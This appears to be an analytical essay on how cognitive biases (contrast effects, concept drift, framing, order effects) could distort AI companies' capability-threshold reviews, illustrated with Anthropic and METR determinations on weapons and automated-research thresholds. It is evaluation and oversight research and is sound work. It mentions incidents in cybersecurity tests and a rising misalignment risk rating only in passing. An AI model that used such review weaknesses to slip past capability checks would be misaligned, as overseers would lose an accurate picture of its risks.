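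In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to alternate their decisions more than the merits of the cases could explain. The tendency was stronger after longer runs of the same decision and weaker among more experienced people. They considered the gambler's fallacy the most likely explanation but could not completely rule out contrast effects.

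Each of the three settings has a different weakness. The asylum cases did not arrive in a strictly random order, and nobody knows which decisions were correct. Similar cases may have arrived together, but that would make consecutive decisions more alike, which would hide the effect. The loan officers saw applications in random order, but they were in an experiment, not approving new loans. In baseball, cameras record where each pitch went, so researchers can identify wrong calls, but pitchers choose their next pitch partly in response to the last call.

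Juries have shown the opposite pattern. At the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, juries once heard many cases in succession. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) found in *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making* that these juries were more likely to convict after convicting in the previous case. This looks like assimilation, though scheduling similar cases together could produce some of the same pattern.

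The closest parallel to a review team may be an auditor with several clients. Most experiments on going-concern judgments vary the order of evidence about one company, but Bhattacharjee, Maletta and Moreno (2007), in *The Cascading of Contrast Effects on Auditors' Judgments*, studied auditors who judged one client after another. They found contrast between clients, and the distortion in an early judgment carried over into later judgments that depended on it. Auditors in an experiment judge clients much closer together in time than they usually would at work, which probably makes contrast stronger.

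AI models come out weeks or months apart, but employees often keep using the old model alongside the new one. One result from Anthropic's September review could be a contrast effect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology overall, but the biology experts who had tried to get weapons help from both models rated the new one the same or lower. Mythos 5.1 may have been no better at that kind of help, or Mythos 5 may have raised the experts' expectations, so that an equally useful answer impressed them less. Ratings from experts who had never seen Mythos 5 would help distinguish these explanations.

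### A formula for judging by comparison

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for how the surrounding cases affect a rating. According to his range-frequency theory, people judge a case partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest cases they have in mind, and partly by how many of the others it beats:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). R is the range value, which is how far the score being judged is above the lowest score, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest scores. F is the frequency value, the share of the other scores that it exceeds. The weight w sets how much R and F each count, with 0.5 weighting them equally.

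Suppose a model scores 70 on a test, and reviewers remember one of two sets of earlier scores.

| Earlier scores | Range value | Frequency value | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 50, 90 | 50/70 = 0.71 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 60, 80, 90, 95 | 10/35 = 0.29 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.27 |

The model's score is the same, but it looks strong in the first set and weak in the second.

A model's rating can also fall when neither the model nor the range changes. If three models that score 75, 80 and 85 are added to the first set, the range value of the model that scored 70 stays at 0.71. But that model now beats only three of seven others, so its rating drops from 0.73 to 0.57. Reviewers who called a model "strong" only if it was rated 0.73 or higher would have applied the word to a score of 70 before. Now a score of 75 would be rated 0.68 and a score of 80 would be rated 0.79, so the score needed for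 "strong" has risen by between 5 and 10 points without anyone deciding to raise it.

The theory describes ratings such as "weak" or "strong", which get much of their meaning from comparison. Judgments are less likely to drift this way when the question has its own unit, such as how many working days a task would take without AI, or when there is a fixed human benchmark. For example, Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test with images. That is slightly above Mythos 5's 0.56, but more than two and a half times the human experts' average of 0.221.

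### When the category itself moves

A yes-or-no category can shift just as a rating can. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People also widened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when examples became rare. Warning participants about the change or paying them to be consistent did not prevent the effect with the dots.

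When blue dots became more common instead of rarer, people's idea of blue became narrower. If capability reviewers behave similarly, they may gradually require more of a model before they say that it can "substitute" for a scarce expert, as capable models become common. Answers that would have seemed expert in 2024 might then seem ordinary.

Later researchers have disputed the explanation more than the result. Robert Wilson argued in 2018 that people's known tendency to be influenced by their last few choices and the last few items they saw could produce the effect without any lasting change in the concept. Levari (2022) connected the effect to Parducci's theory in *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. Whichever explanation is right, a reviewer could apply a different standard to the same evidence.

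Feedback matters more for capability reviews. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu and colleagues (2021) replicated the widening of the category when people did not learn whether they were right. When people did get feedback, the effect reversed, and they missed more of the rare cases. Reviewers seldom learn whether a determination was right, so their situation is closer to the version without feedback. However, they judge a few models a year from long written reports, whereas the participants judged hundreds of dots in a single session. A written threshold also gives reviewers a reference point, such as CB-2's comparison with the AI of 2023.

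Anthropic has taken some steps that keep its standards fixed. In July it added measures to a test of RNA sequence design because they distinguished recent models better than the old measures did, but it still used the old measures to decide whether a score was notable. It also compares new models' general capability with a trend line drawn through the models released before Mythos Preview. If it redrew the line after each release, fast progress would gradually start to look normal.

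Other fixed standards have become less useful. Opus 5 beat the top human benchmarks on all but two of Anthropic's old "rule-out" tests of AI research, and the company now reports those results mainly to compare models. Reviewers therefore depend more on comparisons between models, which contrast and assimilation can distort.

### When an earlier determination settles a later one

Comparing a model with its predecessors can be perfectly sound. If a threshold depends on how capable a model is, some conclusions follow directly from an earlier determination:

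| | Earlier model had not crossed | Earlier model had crossed |
|---|---|---|
| New model is weaker | Not crossed | Undecided |
| New model is stronger | Undecided | Crossed |

Anthropic used this logic in its June determinations on Sonnet 5. It found Sonnet 5 less capable on every automated test of AI research than Mythos 5, which it had judged three weeks earlier to be below the AI research threshold. On novel weapons, it found Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8, an earlier model it had judged more clearly than Mythos 5. It therefore ran only automated biology tests and skipped the trials with people. As with Mythos 5, it applied the CB-1 safeguards because it already treated a weaker model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold.

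The inference requires the new model to be weaker in the abilities that the threshold concerns, because models can be stronger in one area and weaker in another. Opus 5, for example, was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws but about level with it on automated biology tests. The earlier determination must also have been correct. If Anthropic clears three weaker models because it cleared Mythos 5, a mistake about Mythos 5 could undermine all three decisions, so they are not independent confirmations.

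A judgment that an earlier model had not crossed a threshold cannot settle whether a more capable model has. Anthropic had judged Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on automated research by comparing them with a more capable model. Mythos 5 was its most capable model yet, so in June Anthropic examined the threshold directly instead of relying on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model". It considered how well Mythos 5 did research inside the company and whether the pace of AI progress had doubled.

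### A close comparison

The July determination on Opus 5 shows how much can depend on deciding which of two models is stronger. In the automated biology tests, Opus 5 generally matched Mythos 5 and sometimes did slightly better. It dealt with misleading training data more consistently when predicting which modified virus shells would assemble. But it did slightly worse on most measures of RNA design when both models could study earlier attempts and their scores.

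Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model for novel weapons work, and that Opus 5 had therefore not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had noticed that Opus 5 often got stuck checking its own work and overestimated the importance of marginal changes. It described one example in detail, an experiment that gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one.

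Mythos 5 had one attempt and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two attempts, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two proteins apart. The other delivered nothing and produced no output in its last eight hours.

Three attempts can't establish much. Suppose the two models were equally likely to finish, with probability p. The chance that Mythos 5 would succeed once and Opus 5 would fail twice is then:

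p × (1 − p) × (1 − p)

This chance is highest when p is one third, at 4/27, or about 15 percent. If Mythos 5 always finished and Opus 5 never did, the chance of the same result would be 100 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 27/4, or about 7, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. This ratio compares the largest possible advantage for Mythos 5 with no advantage, and a smaller advantage would have a lower ratio. The attempts also used an early copy of Opus 5, which may have been worse than the released one.

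Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run such experiments at scale. It argued, plausibly, that the experiments revealed weaknesses that short, well-defined tests miss. But excessive checking is a habit, not a lack of knowledge, so a skilled team might be able to correct it with better instructions. Anthropic itself says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult even for experts.

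The reasoning was also partly circular. Anthropic skipped the trials with people on the grounds that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5, but those trials could have shown whether it did. The comparison also had practical consequences. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with new restrictions on advanced biology research, but it gave Opus 5 the same level of biological safeguards as the weaker Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic said that when Fable 5's restrictions blocked a request, the latest Opus model would answer instead. If that arrangement continued, Opus 5 would have started receiving those requests in July.

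None of this shows that Opus 5 had crossed the threshold. Its performance was similar to that of a model that Anthropic had judged below CB-2 based on much more evidence. But that earlier judgment had been close, so the comparison left little room for error.

### Many small steps

A company can also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold if it only asks whether each new model is much stronger than the last one. Suppose six models score 60, 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80, and the threshold is 75. The company does a full review only if a model scores at least 5 points higher than a reference model.

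| Reference model | Models that get a full review | Crossing found? |
|---|---|---|
| The previous release | None | No |
| The last model to get a full review, starting from 60 | 68 and 76 | Yes, at 76 |

Under the first rule, scores can rise indefinitely without triggering a review, as long as each increase is less than 5 points. Under the second, a model can exceed the threshold by at most 5 points before triggering a review, assuming the scores are accurate and the last review was correct.

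Scores are uncertain, which makes small steps even harder to see. In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability (95 percent interval 158.0 to 167.3), and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95 percent interval 157.3 to 165.4). A 2-point gain from one model to the next would be well within this uncertainty, but five such gains would add up to 10 points.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The company publishes one with most releases, even when the rule doesn't require it, so the reference point keeps moving up. This is harmless, even if capabilities grow in small steps, as long as each analysis compares the model with the threshold itself. If an analysis mainly compares the model with its predecessor, the policy begins to resemble the first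 rule in the table.

The record since June is mixed. Anthropic did not rely only on comparison with earlier models for Mythos 5.1. It brought in experts again and listed weaknesses directly relevant to CB-2, including poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It also kept the extra biology restrictions it had introduced for Mythos 5, which make it less dangerous if the model has crossed the threshold unnoticed. But on automated research, it cleared Mythos 5.1 for the same two reasons it had given for Mythos 5.

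One of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 5 relied on evidence better suited to detecting jumps than gradual change. Anthropic noted that its measures of research speed showed no sudden change when staff began using the model, and that staff had not adopted it as widely as they would a much better one. Both observations could remain true at every release even if research gradually doubled in speed. Anthropic also checked directly for a sustained doubling, which does address the threshold, but published little of that evidence.

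*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026) reports that graders estimated the plans people produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15-day estimate looks like a large gain over Opus 5.5, but it is well below the 40 to 95 days that graders of the crop disease exercise in June estimated for work done with Mythos 5. The scenarios differed, so neither comparison measures how much the models improved.

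"The frog continues to boil", Mowshowitz wrote of these results. He thought it unlikely that this particular improvement had carried the model past CB-2, but doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a crossing in advance. Both views can be right. Suppose each release has a 3 percent chance of being the first to cross, given that none has crossed before, and that reviewers clear each one because a crossing is unlikely. After ten releases, the chance that at least one has crossed is:

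1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26, or 26 percent

The 3 percent is invented, but the point holds for any small chance that reviewers dismiss each time.

He disagreed outright with the November determination on automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, which is a related but different measure. But if METR's estimate is roughly right, the gap between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Knowing that Mythos 5.2 is only slightly better than its predecessor would then not help determine whether it has crossed the threshold.

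## How the wording of the question and the result changes the decision

A framing effect is a difference in judgment caused by wording that leaves the facts unchanged. For example, a speed-up of 1.9 can accurately be described as "less than double" or "nearly double", and the two descriptions could lead reviewers to different conclusions about a threshold set at 2. In a capability review, framing effects can come from the question reviewers answer, the description of a test result, or the number or words that summarize the uncertainty.

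### Has it crossed, or can anyone rule that out?

A company can ask reviewers whether a model has crossed a threshold, or whether they can rule out a crossing. Reviewers who see a 30 percent chance of a crossing might well answer no to both questions. The company would then clear the model if it requires proof of a crossing before it acts, but strengthen safeguards if it requires proof that the model has not crossed.

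The two questions set different burdens of proof, and choosing between them is a policy decision about which mistake is worse. Suppose p is the probability that the model has crossed, K is the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L is the cost of leaving a dangerous model without them. Adding the safeguards makes sense when going without them has the higher expected cost:

p × L > (1 − p) × K, which means p > K / (K + L)

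If missing a crossing and wrongly declaring one are equally bad, the company should act when the probability of a crossing exceeds 50 percent. If missing one is 19 times as bad, it should act above 5 percent. The burden of proof can also reasonably differ between thresholds. Anthropic presumed that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, the lower weapons threshold, but did not presume the same about CB-2.

A framing effect, by contrast, is an error under any of these rules. Suppose the company's rule is to act above 5 percent. A reviewer who estimates a 30 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, but writes "not crossed" because the form asked "Has the model crossed?", has misapplied the rule. Wording could also change the estimate itself. If reviewers give a 30 percent chance that the model has crossed, comparable reviewers asked for the chance that it has not should say 70 percent.

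In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir found that people can give inconsistent answers when asked whom to choose and whom to reject. Participants read about two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every respect, and the other had both strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as frequent work travel. Asked who should get custody, 64 percent chose the second parent. Asked who should be denied custody, 55 percent also chose the second parent, although consistent answers would have put that figure at 36 percent. Shafir argued that people look for reasons to award custody when asked the first question and reasons to deny it when asked the second.

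A model with excellent results and serious flaws resembles the second parent, but this effect may not be reliable. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the custody problem with thousands of people in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, and found a small effect in the opposite direction.

Experiments with auditors also give only limited support for the idea that a question's wording changes which evidence people use. Kida (1984), in *The Impact of Hypothesis-Testing Strategies on Auditors' Use of Judgment Data*, asked some auditors whether a company would fail and others whether it would stay viable, then looked at which facts they considered relevant. Auditors concentrated on signs of failure whichever question they were asked. Trotman and Sng (1989) found that the wording affected which information auditors chose when earlier evidence suggested a healthy company, but not when it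 suggested a failing one. Auditors' habit of looking for trouble may therefore protect them from being swayed by a reassuring question, at least when there are already signs of trouble. A capability reviewer who expects a model to be safe would be less protected.

### Seventy percent solved or thirty percent failed

There is stronger evidence that the way a result is described matters. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, physicians and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of living five years but carried an immediate risk of death. Some people read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

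| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Eighteen percent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the death figures. The wording affected physicians as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) found a larger shift in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, where people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected outcome, but only 22 percent did when the description said that 400 people would die. Later replications confirmed the effect, though it was often smaller.

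In both experiments, people chose between options, whereas capability reviewers judge what a result means. Levin and Gaeth (1988) studied a more similar judgment by having people rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". People rated the beef labeled "75% lean" more favorably, but the difference shrank when they tasted it. Direct experience may also reduce the effect of wording in a capability review. An expert who has spent days working with a model can draw on more than the wording of a score, but an executive who reads only the summary may not be able to.

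The same choice of wording arises with real capability results. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the Mythos 5.2 system card about an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic reported that 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. It could as accurately have written that 3 of 16 did not say this. The first wording draws attention to how much the model helped, while the second draws attention to the people who might have managed without it. The choice matters less when a report gives both numbers.

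Reacting to wording can be rational. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A reader who sees that a model "still fails 30 percent of tasks" may correctly infer that the writer expected fewer failures. But a reviewer who treats that expectation as further evidence about the model would count the writer's opinion as a test result.

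### A number, a range or "very low"

Words for probability mean different things to different people, even to people who agreed on the wording together. Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote intelligence estimates for the US government, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 percent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

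Two phrases that convey the same probability can also lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people whether they would recommend a medical treatment. About nine in ten did if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did if its benefit was "quite uncertain". People understood both phrases to mean a chance of roughly one in three. Readers of a capability report could therefore respond differently if it says there is "some possibility" that a model has crossed a threshold than if it says this is "quite uncertain".

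In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a study of 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, whereas stating in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The participants were members of the public reading about topics such as unemployment, but the result gives companies little reason to leave out a range for fear of making their findings look unreliable.

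A label such as "low" can also combine the size of a risk with the company's confidence in its estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in its September system card that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader can't tell from the labels alone whether Anthropic's best estimate rose, its uncertainty grew, or both.

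### A survey with no answer below 50 percent

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The question, the possible answers and the summary of the results were all disputed.

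According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would both have ticked that box. Even if every employee had ticked it, the result could not have shown that they considered the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

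The survey's wording also favored one answer. Its opening described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's policy at the time, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could anchor employees toward understating what the model could do, and recommended neutral wording. It called the wording a minor problem and the missing answer options a significant one. That ranking seems right, because the missing options made the answers uninformative whatever employees believed, while the effect of the wording is a guess.

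Five employees initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more skeptical on reflection. METR's review confirms that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

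One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic originally wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold, and METR objected in its review that this counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one had not answered. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. That error would make the model look more capable. The survey's framing would have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

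Despite these criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even though its evidence was too weak to establish it. Nobody gave employees a neutral survey, so we don't know how they would have answered one.

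METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and rewording the survey could not fix this problem. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, used an updated threshold for automated AI research. A few months later, the acceleration part of that threshold required a much closer decision.

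### Less than two, or roughly two

The acceleration threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the August report, which covered the period up to July 15, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

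METR read the private version and published its review on November 5. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work would produce 1.97 years of normal progress, which is about 11 days short of a doubling. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases are true of 1.97, but "less than two" is also true of 1.1, which would have been much less concerning. Anthropic had a reason for its wording, since the threshold was 2 and it suspected its estimate was too high. The more serious problem was that it left out its own view that the true figure might exceed 2. A reader of the public report could reasonably have concluded that the company had ruled this out.

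METR and Anthropic disagreed little about whether the company had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR thought it plausible that the company had, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. It mainly objected that the public version understated the acceleration.

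Anthropic's statements changed quickly over the following months. The filings in the table are drafts of the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Speed-up below a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 system card | The model's effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends |
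| October 26 | First public filing | Anthropic might recognize a significant acceleration only afterward |
| November 2 | Amended filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | A crossing by July 15 is plausible |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model does not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

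The September wording is reassuring only if the trend is safely below a doubling. If progress was already 1.97 times the baseline, a model in line with current trends would keep it just short of a doubling.

### What an estimate of 1.9 can and can't show

On the same day as its review, METR published a separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving by October. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. After October 2025, scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes values above and below 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether the factor is at least 2.

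A rough calculation can turn the interval into a probability. Assume that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, and that 1.9 is the middle value. A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so:

standard deviation = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 = 0.159

distance from 1.9 to 2 = (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations

If the bell curve is centered on 1.9, a factor of 2 lies 0.32 standard deviations above the center, which gives about a 37 percent chance that the factor exceeds 2. But the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.05. Centering the curve there instead, a choice few readers would notice, raises the chance to 56 percent and changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably".

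| Chance that the factor exceeds 2 | Act if a crossing is more likely than not | Act unless the chance is below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | No action | Action |
| 56% | Action | Action |

Under the stricter rule, the decision is the same whichever calculation is right. Here, the burden of proof affects the decision more than a slightly more precise estimate would.

These percentages are only an illustration, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Under the policy, progress must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was 1.2 times METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 by METR's measure would be about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.2) by the policy's. Brinsa notes that progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make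 the later increase look larger than it was.

The interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. After considering all the evidence it had, including material that Anthropic redacted, most of the METR team thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

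Much of this detail is lost when people summarize the result in one number. Chan and Huamani (2026) opened their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned only later that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without trend lines because the original "frames things strongly". In one redrawn version, a one-time jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the scores well.

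A different question produces a much larger number. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with computing power, so she estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labor:

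labor speed-up = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

She raises this to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The match with 12 is weak confirmation, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But the calculation shows why a survey about productivity can't replace a measurement of progress. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes productivity from progress.

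### Two documents, one day apart

In its November 10 filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It did not rely on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, did not count that model as meeting the threshold.

The two statements can both be true because they answer different questions. The policy's condition is met if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast is enough. This makes sense because, as Zinner points out, the research behind the tested models is already over by the time their scores show faster progress. A company that waited for the scores would apply its safeguards late.

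A doubling also describes how fast a series of models is improving, so "Has this model crossed?" is an awkward question to ask about it. One model can be a modest improvement on the last, as the comparison of successive releases showed, while the whole series advances at twice the old rate. People who read only the system card would have learned that the answer was no, and those who read only the filing that it was yes. The card could have reduced the risk of confusion by stating that the company-wide question was still open.

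New evidence arrived along with the change of wording, so none of this shows that the wording caused the change of verdict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates of the speed-up that rose from at least 1.5 in one recent system card to about 1.7 in another, and then to about 1.9 when METR included unreleased models. The unreleased models made it much harder to defend the view that capability had jumped once and then progressed at the old rate, which could still be argued from the public models alone. METR (2026) had also concluded in September, from tests and information Anthropic supplied, that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

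People who saw similar evidence reached different judgments. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted material, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

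Outsiders can't tell how much of the November decision came from new data and how much from a different reading of the old data. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

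## Review designs that reduce order effects

Reviewers have to read the evidence in some order, but a developer can try to reduce the effect of that order. It can give different reviewers the evidence in different orders, withhold some documents until reviewers have recorded a view, or make the verdict depend less on anyone's overall impression. Nobody appears to have tested these designs in a capability review, and tests in other fields have had mixed results.

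### Different orders for different reviewers

Counterbalancing means giving different reviewers the same evidence in different orders. The order may still sway each reviewer, but the errors tend to cancel when the company combines their judgments. In the belief-adjustment example, one reviewer ended at 42 percent, and another who read the same two results in reverse ended at 58 percent. Their average is 50 percent, the answer Bayes' rule gives.

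A company can't use every possible order, because even ten documents have more than 3.6 million. It can sort the evidence into a few packs and rotate those instead. With four packs, four orders are enough to put each pack in each position once and to have each pack come directly after every other pack once:

| Reviewer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
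| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Some documents have to stay together, such as a correction and the test it corrects. Every result also needs to be labeled with its date and model snapshot so that nobody mistakes the reading order for the order in which the tests were run.

Averaging removes only the errors that order causes. In the second experiment with German auditors, averaging the two orders would still leave a drop of about 5 points, perhaps because the auditors took bad news more seriously than good.

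A single reviewer who is very sensitive to order can also distort an average. If three reviewers say 50 percent and the fourth says 10, the mean is 40 but the median is 50. The median is safer if order affects a minority of people very strongly, as it did in Sarnoff's card experiment.

The main drawback of a panel is that several people have to read the whole file. The panel also doesn't help if one executive then reads the file in a single order and decides without using the panel's figure.

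### Everything on one page

Reviewers who see all the results side by side can still see the early ones when they reach the late ones. In the experiments with two conflicting signals, showing them side by side brought the average estimate almost exactly to the correct one in two of three cases. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of primacy and recency, concludes that the amount of information and people's reliance on recall probably both influence these effects. A table with one row per result would at least reduce reliance on recall.

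However, somebody has to summarize a 16-hour exercise in one table row, and every reviewer then reads that person's wording. Direct comparison can also make an unusual item too prominent. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* reports an experiment with police lineups in which some of the photographs were edited so that the suspect stood out. This increased biased choices of the suspect when witnesses saw all the photographs together, but not significantly when they saw them one at a time. Reviewers might be drawn in the same way to one spectacular result in a table of ordinary ones.

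Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate side-by-side method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In principle, filling in the whole table should stop an early favorite from dominating.

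In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses that the British Cabinet Office taught to intelligence analysts. Participants assessed a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, the method reduced neither serial position effects (primacy and recency) nor confirmation bias. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it had only about a 45 percent chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation.

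Other tests of the method have also been discouraging. Dhami (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The method may also have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

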